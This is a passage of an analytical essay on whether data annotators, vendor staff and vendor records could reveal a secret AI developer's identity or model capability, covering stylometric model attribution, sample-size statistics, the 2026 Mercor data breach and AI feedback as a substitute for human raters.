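Much of what identifies a model is its use of ordinary words. ChatGPT favored "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". A much simpler program using only the frequency of words and word pairs still got 85.5% right. To find out what else identifies a model, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

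| Change to the answers | Answers the classifier attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Another model translates them into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Another model paraphrases them | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting left, such as headings and bold type | 73.1% |
| Another model summarizes them in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

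The figures for paraphrase and translation suggest that disguising a model's writing is difficult. But each classifier was trained on answers altered in the same way as those it was tested on, so an investigator would need to know or guess which disguise the customer had used.

A secret developer has a better reason not to disguise the answers: it would spoil the data. If annotators compare paraphrases of two memos, their choices may reflect the paraphrasing model's wording, and the developer would be training its own model on judgments of text that model didn't write. Summaries hide the source better but lose most of what the annotator is there to judge. The developer can delete a logo without harming the data, because annotators don't need it to judge the answers.

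A model is easier to identify from several answers than from one. The classifier is right 91.4% of the time on one paraphrased answer. If its mistakes were independent, it would be right on at least two of three answers about 98% of the time (0.914³ + 3 × 0.914² × 0.086). Its mistakes are not fully independent, since an unusual subject could cause errors on all three, but an annotator who rates dozens of answers a week sees more than enough text.

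The method is better at recognizing a family of models than a particular member of it. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart four sizes of the same Qwen model from Alibaba, it was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But post-training changes a model's style so much that a classifier could tell a Qwen model's answers before post-training from those after it 96.8% of the time. An early checkpoint might therefore not resemble the finished model an investigator has on file.

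The five chatbots in the main test date from 2024, and later models may be easier or harder to tell apart. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) builds on these results and examines whether models that work with images as well as text have similar signatures.

In practice, an annotator couldn't do this analysis alone, because it requires collecting thousands of answers from every candidate model and training the classifier. An inspectorate could do that with modest effort. The annotator would supply samples of the unknown model's writing, but copying them out of the vendor's system would probably break the confidentiality agreement.

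### Models that nobody has on file

The classifier has a more basic limitation, which matters most for a secret model: it can only choose among models it has seen. Classifiers of this kind normally give each candidate a score, s, and convert the scores into probabilities:

P(model 1) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄) + exp(s₅))

If the first model scores 2 and the other four score 0, the classifier gives the first a probability of about 65%. As with a reward model's scores, only the differences between scores matter. If the text resembles none of the five models' writing and every score falls by 10, the first model still gets about 65%. The classifier cannot answer "none of these" because the probabilities always add up to 100%.

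Sun and colleagues tested this by adding Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five chatbots, training the classifier on five of the six models, and then giving it answers from the sixth. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of its answers to ChatGPT. When they left out DeepSeek, it attributed 76.0% to Phi-4. Collecting more samples would make things worse, because an investigator with 100 answers from Grok would see the classifier attribute about 83 of them to ChatGPT and might feel quite sure of the result.

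An investigator could add a rule that rejects any text too unlike that of every known model. A secret model trained from scratch might then come out as "unknown", which would be more accurate. But so would a new model from a legitimate startup or an unreleased version of a familiar product. Hunter Alpha, for example, would have come out as unknown in March 2026, and Xiaomi had no obligation to declare it.

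A secret model could also resemble a public one because its developer trained it on the public model's outputs. This is called distillation, and it transfers style along with content. Sun and colleagues took two different raw models, one from Meta and one from Google, and trained both on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5% of the time before this training and 59.8% of the time afterwards, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also trained two copies of one raw model on answers from two different models, and a classifier could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

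A secret model distilled from a well-known chatbot can write recognizably like that chatbot, which can conceal who trained it. An annotator who recognized the style would probably assume that the chatbot's maker was the customer and see nothing to report. A covert program might even choose distillation partly for this reason.

### A sponsor behind a front company

An annotator or inspector can recognize Google's logo or Claude's prose from having seen it before. To identify an unknown sponsor, they would need something that links the work to an organization that has put no mark on it.

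Suppose a front company buys ratings of debt memos and says it is building software for banks. It might even let the vendor give its name to the credit analyst rating them. She would then know who the customer was and have a document to prove it, but she would be wrong about whose model she was training. Analyzing the memos wouldn't correct her. If they resemble a public model's output, the obvious explanation is that a small software firm is renting that model, as many do. If they resemble no public model's output, perhaps the firm has trained its own.

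Real customers can also be unfamiliar to annotators. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor has been planning an office in Asia and looking for clients among Chinese AI developers. An American annotator who uses ChatGPT every day might recognize its style but not know what most Chinese models sound like.

Some annotators never see a model's writing. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* summarizes an investigation by the magazine Rest of World into Kenyans who label video clips for Chinese AI companies, up to 26,000 clips per person a day. Middlemen recruit them through online forms, direct them in WhatsApp groups and pay them by mobile phone. The workers have no formal contracts and often don't know which company they work for, but they could give an inspector a middleman's phone number and describe some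 of the videos.

Workers have tried to trace their customers through data protection law, which in Europe gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds on them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* describes five content moderators who made such requests to reveal hidden supply networks. One of them, Kauna Malgwi, had moderated Facebook posts for the outsourcing firm Sama, and was able to write to both Sama and Meta because she already knew their names. The credit analyst could write only to the vendor and the front company, and both could answer truthfully without mentioning the sponsor, which had never held her data.

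## What the work reveals about how capable the model is

An annotator who can't identify a model's owner may still learn how capable the model is, but she has to see enough of its work on a subject she knows. How much she sees depends mostly on the kind of task she is given.

### What each kind of work shows

People who write demonstrations or rubrics from scratch see the least of what the model can do, and often see none of its output. Even workers who imitate a model's thinking may see none of it. Dzieza describes people who write an ideal answer and then explain every step they took, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The worker writes all of this "reasoning trace", and the model later learns from it.

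The instructions can reveal more about a model than the task does. A contractor could learn of the chatbot's faults from the exposed Bard manuals that Ticong describes before seeing any of its answers. A covert program could leave such details out, but its annotators would then have less idea of what to aim for.

Annotators who compare answers see samples of the model's work. According to Techzine, which draws on a TechCrunch report, Google's contractors had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide whether Gemini or Anthropic's Claude had answered better. That is long enough to recalculate a debt ratio and read part of a loan contract. But ordinary prompts reveal little about the most a model can do. Two models may both write a sound one-page debt memo even if only one could plan the restructuring of a bankrupt airline.

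People who write problems to defeat the model see much more of its limits. Dzieza explains that developers sometimes want rubrics only for requests their AI can't yet handle, so Mercor asks its workers for "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. A similar job on Scale's platform Outlier, *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, asks for a medical question that will "stump the AI model or cause it to 'break'", along with a definitive solution. The vendor Mindrift also recruits for this work, and its *What does it mean to “break” the model?* (2026) presents it as a way to uncover hidden weaknesses.

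When a stumper fails, the writer learns that the model can solve that problem. One of Dzieza's interviewees found it really hard to stump models with requests for inventory-management dashboards. Models also fail in unexpected places. They may solve advanced physics questions and then tell a traveler to change between train lines that don't connect. The writer can also see what the model does after a mistake. Outlier's *What it takes to catch AI when it's confidently wrong* advises checking whether the model notices its error when asked to look again, and whether it recovers once it has the fact it missed.

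Contractors learn the most about a model's capability from checking long runs, in which it works through a whole job with tools. The full record of a run shows, for example, whether the model found a loan contract at once or opened forty wrong files first, which the finished memo doesn't reveal. The closest documented case is a team in Dzieza's feature that received the files of an imaginary company and tried to stump a model working in the company's simulated office.

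Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and startups for the research organization Epoch AI, also describe "gold trajectories", which are complete successful runs that a person has verified. The verifier has to follow the model step by step. Failed runs can be even more informative, because they can show why the model failed. In *New Frontier of AI*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Scale AI attributed 70–80% of agents' failures on one test with images to misreading the image rather than poor reasoning.

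### OpenAI's bankers

In one OpenAI project, contractors wrote material from scratch and also got a look at the model. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were working on the project, code-named Mercury. They came from firms such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs and earned $150 an hour. Applicants had to pass a 20-minute interview with a chatbot and tests on financial statements and spreadsheet skills.

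Each banker was expected to submit about one Excel workbook a week, modeling a deal such as a restructuring or a stock market listing, with a prompt written in plain language. A reviewer sent back comments, and the banker fixed any problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems. The bankers didn't need to see the AI's own work to do this, but OpenAI also gave them early access to the AI it was building for junior bankers' tasks.

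El Chmouri doesn't say which version it was or how freely they could use it. A banker who could give it the deals she had just modeled by hand could have judged it very well, since she already had a reviewed answer to each.

### How many problems it takes to notice a better model

Suppose a banker in that position knows that public models solve 30% of the problems she writes, but doesn't know that the hidden model solves 50%. She won't learn much from ten problems, because a model with a true rate of 30% has a 15% chance of solving five or more of them.

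She can calculate how many problems she needs once she has decided how often she is willing to be wrong. Suppose she accepts a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a model that is no better than the public ones, and wants an 80% chance of noticing one that really does solve 50%. With p₀ for the public rate and p₁ for the hidden model's rate, the usual approximation is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

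The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.842 from the 80%. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the gap she hopes to detect. For 30% and 50%, the numerator is 0.754 + 0.421 = 1.175. Dividing by the gap of 0.2 gives 5.87, and squaring that gives 34.5, so she needs about 35 problems. That number depends heavily on the size of the gap.

| Hidden model solves | Problems needed, if public models solve 30% |
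|---|---|
| 40% | about 136 |
| 50% | about 35 |
| 60% | about 16 |
| 70% | about 9 |

She might raise the alarm if the model solves 16 or more of the 35 problems. Calculated exactly, that rule has a 3.6% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of catching the better model, so she would need a few more problems to reach 80%.

A contractor would need months to write 35 difficult problems. The retail expert whose limit at Mercor fell from eight hours per task to three and a half would need 280 hours at the first limit and about 120 at the last. At five hours a week, roughly the average for Mercor's active workers, the work would take from six months to just over a year. A Mercury banker who wrote one problem a week would need eight months.

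By then the public models will probably have improved, so her 30% will be out of date. If she also has to measure a current public model on a separate set of problems, the requirement rises to about 74 problems per model.

An inspector who collected such reports would also receive false alarms. If 1,000 annotators each applied the 16-of-35 rule to a model no better than the public ones, about 36 would raise the alarm by chance. Some of the correct alarms would concern legal models, because developers routinely show annotators unreleased models, and a new model is normally better than those already on sale.

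### Problems selected for difficulty

The calculation assumes that the banker's problems are a fair sample of her work. Stumpers are not a fair sample, because the writer submits only the problems that defeat the model. The model's success rate on her accepted work would be zero however capable it is. To judge its ability, she would have to count the drafts she threw away, which should average 0.4 per accepted problem if the model solves 30% of her drafts, and one if it solves 50%. This count would also fall as she got better at finding the model's weak spots.

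The comparison is even more misleading if the contractor first tunes her problems on a public model. The retail expert did this when her time ran short, asking ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to word her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. If a contractor keeps only the problems that ChatGPT fails, ChatGPT scores zero on her set by construction. A hidden model with unrelated weaknesses would still solve 30% of the problems, so it would look much better to her than ChatGPT even if it were no better overall.

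Customers also select problems by how often the model solves them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want the model to solve a task in at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128, because a model can't learn by trial and error from a task it always fails. Once it succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may drop the task for harder ones. If a tester sees the model solve about a third of such a collection in both March and September, the model may not have changed, or it may have improved a great deal while the tasks got harder.

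The developer also sees many more attempts than the tester. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success. A tester who sees one attempt will almost certainly see a failure, and may conclude that the model can't do the task.

The 35 problems should also be independent of each other, and a banker's often aren't. She might write five variations on each of seven deals, and a model that does well on one variation will tend to do well on the other four. If the correlation between variations is 0.3, the number of problems required grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, to 77.

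### Old, mixed and weak samples

An annotator can't be sure all the answers come from one model. Google's contractors noticed references to Claude on a platform they used for work on Gemini. If half the banker's answers come from the hidden model and half from a public one, and she can't tell them apart, she will see a success rate of 40% rather than 50% and will need 136 problems instead of 35.

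Quality checks add more model responses of uncertain age. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend that the planted questions used to catch careless workers have very certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. An annotator who can't recognize these checks can't exclude them from her count, and the responses in them may come from a model the developer retired months ago.

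A customer that wants to hide its progress could go further and show annotators only an early checkpoint or a smaller model. The data would probably be worse, because problems too hard for an old checkpoint may be easy for the current one, and ratings of clumsy memos don't help much in choosing between two good memos.

Showing annotators no model might be cheaper. The developer could buy problems from experts who write them without seeing the model, then test the problems itself and throw away those that are too easy or impossible. Most of Barber and Denain's price estimates fall between $200 and $2,000 per task. If each task costs $1,000 and half are useless, each usable one costs $2,000. That is still less than the roughly $2,400 a developer spends on computing per task during reinforcement learning, according to a Mechanize estimate they cite. The developer would lose some advice from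 people who know the model's habits, but a secret program may well accept that.

### Fluent answers that are wrong

Annotators can also misjudge the answers they do see. Dzieza writes that training on people's ratings produced chatbots that were very good at sounding smart but too unreliable to be useful. Outlier, which sells this kind of judgment, says the hardest part of the job is telling a confident wrong answer from a right one. It says experts catch errors that others miss, but gives no error rates.

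The hedge fund Bridgewater ran into the problem when it tried to automate the sorting of financial news with Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* reports that cheap outside contractors first labeled the documents and got many of them wrong, though the fund's investors found the same decisions trivial. For example, a headline about a threat of new tariffs on China mattered to the investors, but one about a claim to Greenland didn't. To find likely errors, the companies trained a model on the flawed labels and flagged documents where its label differed from the contractor's. The investors then reviewed only those documents. The Decoder doesn't give the share of wrong labels, and the contractors were judging news rather than a chatbot's prose. Still, the case suggests that knowledge of the subject matters a lot even when the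 question looks simple.

Fairly small grading errors can ruin the banker's test. Suppose she recognizes every correct answer but also accepts one wrong answer in five, perhaps because a deal depends on tax law that she doesn't know. That rate is plausible, since many preference datasets reportedly contain more than 20% noise. A model that truly solves 30% of her problems will then appear to solve 44% (0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70). If she got her original 30% from careful checks against an answer key, the 16-of-35 rule will now raise a false alarm about half the time, instead of 3.6% of the time.

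She could avoid most of those false alarms by judging public models just as carelessly. But the real 20-point gap would then look like 16 points, because the better model would appear to solve 60% of problems and the public models 44%. She would need about 59 problems instead of 35.

By contrast, once a strong model solves every task the banker can write and check, she knows only that it is at least as good as she is at her own work. A later version could be much better without her seeing any difference.

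### What the developer wants and what it has

Someone who sees no model output can still tell from the subjects of the tasks what the developer wants its model to do. Mercury made OpenAI's interest in banking clear in October 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised a staff job for an investment banking expert, at up to $205,000 a year plus equity. The job, according to the advertisement quoted by SoylentNews, was to design realistic tasks and "diagnose model failures". On September 10, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* announced a product for financial research and modeling that runs on GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* (Lucy, 2026) adds that the product draws on data from firms such as PitchBook and may threaten the role of junior analysts.

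So a banker on Mercury could have guessed at such a product almost eleven months before it came out, though the dates don't prove that her spreadsheets helped to train GPT-6 Astra. She also couldn't have learned from the subject of the work alone how close the AI of October 2025 was to being able to do her old job.

Developers buy tasks both to teach a skill and to measure one, and the same task could serve either purpose. An employee of a startup that builds reinforcement learning environments told Barber and Denain that training accounts for perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests as testing. But the sellers often don't know what a customer does with a particular task, and the task writers presumably know even less.

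Under some agreements, such as one that restricted the use of AI to do AI research, the subject of a task might alone be a warning. But outsiders may be least likely to see those tasks. Barber and Denain write that developers' reasons for building environments with their own staff include keeping training priorities confidential and having their own expertise in AI research.

### Why ability doesn't reveal computing power

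Most proposed limits on AI development apply to computing power, numbers of chips or the data centers that hold them. An annotator's screen shows none of these. The same memo could come from a large model or from a smaller one with better training, and from a data center anywhere in the world. An annotator can't learn much from the speed of the reply either, because it depends on how many chips are answering requests at that moment. A developer can train a model on 50,000 chips and use only eight to answer its annotators.

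A contractor might use the $2,400 estimate to work out spending on computing from the number of tasks, but only very roughly. A banker who had written 35 problems would get $84,000. If she somehow learned that the developer had bought 10,000 tasks, she would get $24 million. That is about 0.13% of OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026, which Barber and Denain put at around $19 billion. The estimate leaves out pre-training, and a secret developer might spend ten times as much on each task or a tenth as much.

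A jump in quality is weak evidence of a larger training run, because better methods can also produce such a jump. In Bridgewater's tests, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT were right about 50% of the time with a basic prompt. Expert-written instructions and a clearer rating scale raised their accuracy to the mid-70s, without retraining or more chips. That gain was larger than the 20-point gap the banker was trying to detect.

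Bridgewater and Thinking Machines then fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-235B, on labels that the investors had corrected. The fine-tuned model scored 84.7%, against 78.2% for the best frontier model they tested, and cost nearly 14 times less to run. The companies ran the tests themselves and have products to sell, so an independent test might find a smaller difference. The tests covered only six narrow tasks. Still, a banker who saw only the answers might easily have mistaken the cheaper model for the larger one.

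Methods of using human work also improve. Scale AI reported in its conference talk that rubrics adapted during training, by comparing the model's own answers, outperform fixed rubrics written by people. A developer could therefore get a better model from the same chips and perhaps fewer annotators.

An improvement across many unrelated subjects would be somewhat stronger evidence of a major new training run, because it would be harder to explain by a better prompt or a small set of corrected labels. A banker who judges only finance wouldn't see the improvement in other subjects.

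An inspector should give her report less weight if such jumps often have innocent causes. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has exceeded a limit on computing power, and that a jump like the one she reported would appear in 80% of cases where the developer had done so and in 50% of cases where it had only improved its methods. Her report, if it is correct, then raises the inspector's estimate from 10% to about 15% (0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5)).

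## What vendor managers and vendor records reveal

The banker needed about 35 problems, which took months to write, to tell whether a hidden model solved 50% of them or only 30%. A manager at her vendor could detect a smaller change, from 30% to 35%, in about a week. The banker's formula requires about 530 results for this, and a manager running a project of 500 writers who each finish one problem a week would get 500 results weekly.

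Software that sends each draft to the model can also count discarded drafts. A vendor with projects in law, medicine and programming could see whether a model had improved in all three fields in the same month, which a contractor working in only one field could not.

The vendor's other staff know things annotators never see. Sales staff negotiate with the customer, so they know its name, its budget and probably what it plans to buy next. Project managers get the specification and the deadlines, and they learn when the customer's interest shifts from one subject to another. Reviewers read the work of hundreds of people, engineers connect the vendor's software to the customer's, and accountants send the invoices. But none of these jobs involves the customer's data centers, so these staff can't measure its computing power any better than annotators can.

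A front company would find vendor managers harder to fool than annotators. A credit analyst hired to annotate data has no reason to doubt that a small firm is building software for banks, but the salesperson who negotiates the contract might wonder why that firm wants $20 million worth of physics problems.

### A few dozen insiders

Mercor had about 400 employees in 2026. It doesn't publish how many work for each customer, but its contractors do roughly as much work as 3,900 to 7,800 full-time workers, depending on which payout figure is right, so it has about one employee for every 10 to 20 full-time-equivalent contractors. The last weekly batch of comparisons for Llama 2 took perhaps 520 full-time-equivalent contractors, so at Mercor's ratio it would have needed between 27 and 53 vendor employees.

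Some of those employees wouldn't know the customer's name, since a recruiter can fill places on a project that has only a code name. But executives, lawyers and accountants work for all the customers at once. My guess from these numbers is that a few dozen people at a vendor probably know who a large customer is.

An inspector could learn more from one vendor manager than from a hundred annotators. But a covert program would also find managers easier to control, because it could vet a few dozen people individually and pay them well to stay.

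Managers do change jobs, however. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) describes a lawsuit over Eugene Ling, an executive who had moved from Scale to Mercor the month before. Scale alleged that he had copied over 100 confidential files, some about its plans for a large customer, and passed them to Mercor. It also claimed that Mercor's lawyer had conceded that Ling was now working on that customer's account.

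Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha replied that Ling had old documents in a personal Google Drive, which Mercor had never accessed. He acknowledged that Mercor had hired many people from Scale. Even without documents, all of them could have brought Mercor what they remembered about Scale's customers.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 hackers took records from Mercor itself. A group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026), and Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor told affected workers in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data.

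Mercor has disclosed little about what it lost. In a statement on June 25, at the end of its investigation, Mercor (2026) wrote that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said it had found no evidence that this data was used for fraud, and that no employee data was involved. It also said the impact on customer information was very limited, because many customers have annotators work on the customers' own platforms. It shared the detailed findings with each customer separately.

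Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken much more, up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Nolan writes that its published samples appeared to include Slack data, internal ticketing information and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, and reports of the claim differ. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, put it at hundreds of gigabytes.

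The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks down the stolen data using court filings and the hackers' claims. About three terabytes were interview recordings and identity documents, 939 gigabytes were the source code of Mercor's platform, and 211 gigabytes were a database of users. If that is right, most of the stolen data concerned the workers rather than the models they trained.

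The widely repeated figure of more than 40,000 people affected comes from a lawsuit that Lisa Gill filed on April 1, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Mercor finished its investigation almost three months later and gave no total in its statement or its letter to workers. The figure would be less than 1% of Mercor's registered experts, which fits the phrase "very limited subset", but more than the 30,000 who work in a typical week.

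By late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the plaintiffs alleged the breach had exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. They also alleged that Mercor monitored those computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor said it strongly disputed these "speculative claims".

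A trial could make some of Mercor's internal records public, but many disputes may never reach trial. ClaimsHero, which is recruiting contractors to bring claims, says Mercor's worker agreement requires arbitration, which is normally private. ClaimsHero is therefore filing individual claims in bulk.

### How Mercor's customers responded

Within days of Mercor's confirmation, WIRED reported that Meta had paused all its work with the company indefinitely. Other major developers were reconsidering theirs, according to Mint's summary of the report, *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going, and Anthropic made no public comment.

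Developers were worried about their training methods as well as personal data. Mercor works for several competitors at once, so a single breach might have shown how each selects data, instructs annotators and plans its training, as The Next Web explains. The security firm Halborn warned that attackers who know how OpenAI collects its training data might be better able to corrupt it. When the news of Meta's pause came out, Mercor's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the hackers had reached customer data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the breach would help a competitor.

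Meta's work with Mercor had not resumed by late July, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has since ended the relationship after a security review.

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gave a more positive account to Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. He claimed that every frontier lab had expanded its work with Mercor since the breach, and that every company in the "Magnificent Seven", a group of large American technology companies that includes Meta, was a customer except Tesla. These claims are hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless he was using "customer" loosely or doesn't regard Meta as a frontier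 lab. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers but not Meta.

Mercor recovered quickly. Foody said its annualized revenue had doubled to $2 billion in the four months before July. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, twice its valuation of a year earlier. Its customers may have decided that they had lost little, or, as Lazarus suggests, they may have nowhere else to go for work on this scale.

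### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI's customers had faced a related problem nine months before the breach. In June 2025 Meta invested about $15 billion for 49% of Scale, which also worked for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and several other employees moved to Meta as part of the deal. Meta now employed people who had run a vendor its competitors relied on, and they still knew what they had learned there. Meta's stake didn't automatically give it access to customers' files, and Scale's contracts presumably forbade that access.

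OpenAI and Microsoft left Scale for rivals such as Mercor and Surge, and xAI also stopped using it around mid-2025. Scale cut 14% of its staff in July. Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, although demand for experts was growing anyway.

Several customers left a vendor that wasn't known to have passed any of their data to Meta, while most of Mercor's customers stayed after a confirmed theft. One possible reason is that information about training goes out of date. A thief who lost access on March 30 has no information about projects that began in April, but a rival with a permanent stake in the vendor might learn about each new project as it starts.

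Ordinary business reasons could explain much of this behavior. OpenAI probably did not want its annotation spending to increase the value of Meta's investment. Meta could drop Mercor easily because it owned almost half of a competing vendor. Reporters also found Scale's confidential documents publicly accessible in the same month as the Meta deal, which gave customers a separate reason to leave. The departures show that developers are cautious about vendors, but they are weak evidence of how much a competitor could learn from the records.

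### What a competitor could learn

A complete project archive would be a better guide, because it would hold the specification, the rubrics, the problems and perhaps the model's answers. A competitor could see from these which skills the developer was paying for and which failures worried it most, much as readers of Scale's open manuals could learn about Bard's faults. The competitor could also train on the stolen tasks. Buying 10,000 of them at $1,000 each would have cost $10 million.

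Vendors' archives may also be getting more complete. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated versions of programs such as Excel and Slack for training models. Mercor's experts already wrote the tasks and rubrics for this kind of training. For a project that uses both the simulations and the experts' work, Mercor could now hold everything a competitor needs to run the same training, except a model and chips.

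But tasks lose their value quickly. Developers may drop a task once their model usually solves it, so an archive from last year may be mostly problems that are easy for current models. The Bard manuals, for example, can't have been much use by the time reporters found them.

An archive also leaves out most of what a developer does with the tasks. A competitor couldn't learn from it how long the model trained on each task, how the developer combined the tasks with its own data, or whether they helped. Annotation vendors don't handle pre-training or the training software, and when annotators work on the customer's own platform, the vendor may not have the tasks either. The evidence therefore suggests that annotation records can expose a developer's priorities and its model's weaknesses at a particular time, but it doesn't establish that they expose the developer's methods.

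A record's age matters much less to an inspector than to a competitor. A rubric from 2026 may be useless to a competitor in 2028, but it could still help prove that a company was training a forbidden model in 2026.

### Traces that outlast memory

Contract and payment records are the easiest for an outsider to check. The vendor, the customer and usually a bank have matching entries, so a vendor can't alter its copy without contradicting the others. These records show who paid, how much and when.

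Invoices also allow a rough estimate of how much work was done. 茄子 reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. A $10 million invoice would therefore include about $6.7 million in pay. At $90 an hour, that covers about 74,000 hours, or 37 people working full time for a year.

An invoice can't prove that anyone trained a model, however, and an invoice to a front company identifies only that company. An investigator would need financial intelligence to trace the money further back. Payments to vendors may also become weaker evidence. According to a financial document that The Information obtained, companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $559 million of $614 million. Mercor expects their share to fall below a third by 2030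 as it sells more to startups and large companies in other industries. A front company posing as a maker of banking software would stand out less among those customers, and Mercor's fundraising documents already list Citi as a customer.

Payroll records can show who worked on a code-named project in a particular week, which lets an inspector approach witnesses without waiting for them to come forward. Vendors need workers' tax and bank details to pay them, so even a secretive vendor would have trouble doing without such records unless it paid in cash or through middlemen.

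Of these sources, only task archives can provide much evidence about capability. An inspector could give the problems in a 2026 archive to that year's public models. If the archive contains correct answers to problems that all those models fail, the customer may have had an undeclared model. But someone with a better model in 2028 could write impressive answers and date them 2026, or replace good answers with poor ones.

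A vendor can guard against later changes to a file by computing its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and depositing the hash with an independent party on the same day. If the hash still matches two years later, the file is almost certainly unaltered, although its contents could have been false when the hash was computed.

Screen recordings could give a vendor records of the work annotators do on a customer's platform. If Mercor stored screenshots of workers' computers, as the plaintiffs allege, it may have pictures of tasks and model answers that customers never sent to its servers.

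Assuming one screenshot every ten minutes, 156,000 hours of work a week would produce more than 900,000 images each week. A forger would struggle to produce thousands of images that agree with the payroll and with each other. Deleting real ones is much easier, and a vendor working for a covert program might never record any. An inspector would also need strict rules for handling the images, since some will show workers' private messages or bank accounts.

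Stolen files are weaker evidence than records a vendor hands over under a court order, because the thieves may have altered the files and a company can deny that they are real. Court orders also have limits, especially when the customer is abroad. If Mercor, a San Francisco vendor, wins the Chinese customers that Osawa says it is seeking, it will hold records about developers in two rival countries, and each government may want to see the records about the other country's developers.

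A covert program could tell its vendor to delete everything at the end of each project. That would clear the vendor's servers, but not copies that employees had kept. In the dispute over Ling, Mercor offered to have him destroy the files on his personal drive, and Scale objected that this would destroy key evidence.

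## Whether a model can be trained without contract annotators

A secret program that never hires a vendor leaves no invoices, payroll or task archives for an inspector to find, but it needs another way to get what annotators supply. Commercial developers have spent years looking for one, mostly to save time and money, and their results suggest that a secret program could do without nearly all contract annotators. It would probably still need some experts of its own, and its model would be worse in some areas.

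### AI feedback

Rating answers was one of the first jobs developers gave to models. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without human judgments of which answers were harmful. The researchers wrote 16 principles for a model to apply. In the first stage, a chatbot answered a provocative request, criticized its answer against one principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained a raw model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each request, and another model chose the less harmful one. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices, as it would have with human ones. Crowd workers preferred the finished chatbot to earlier ones that had learned from human judgments of harm.

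In AI feedback, a model produces ratings or critiques that people used to produce. In Anthropic's experiment, it replaced only part of the human work. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI choices about harm and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness. Crowd workers wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests used in the experiment, and a model generated the rest from examples. Crowd workers also made about 18,400 comparisons to test the results.

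If a comparison takes five minutes, as in the estimate for Llama 2, the AI saved about 15,200 hours of rating, or nearly eight people's full-time work for a year. The remaining human comparisons would take about 12,800 hours, or six people's work for a year.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI feedback with human feedback. They had a large Google model, PaLM 2, choose between pairs of answers, and trained a reward model on its choices. They asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results, because the order of two answers can sway a model. They also trained a second reward model on human choices. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small model, and had people judge both copies against the original.

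| What the human judges found | With AI feedback | With human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred its summaries to the original model's | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred its helpful replies to the original model's | 63% | 64% |
| Rated its replies harmless (original model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

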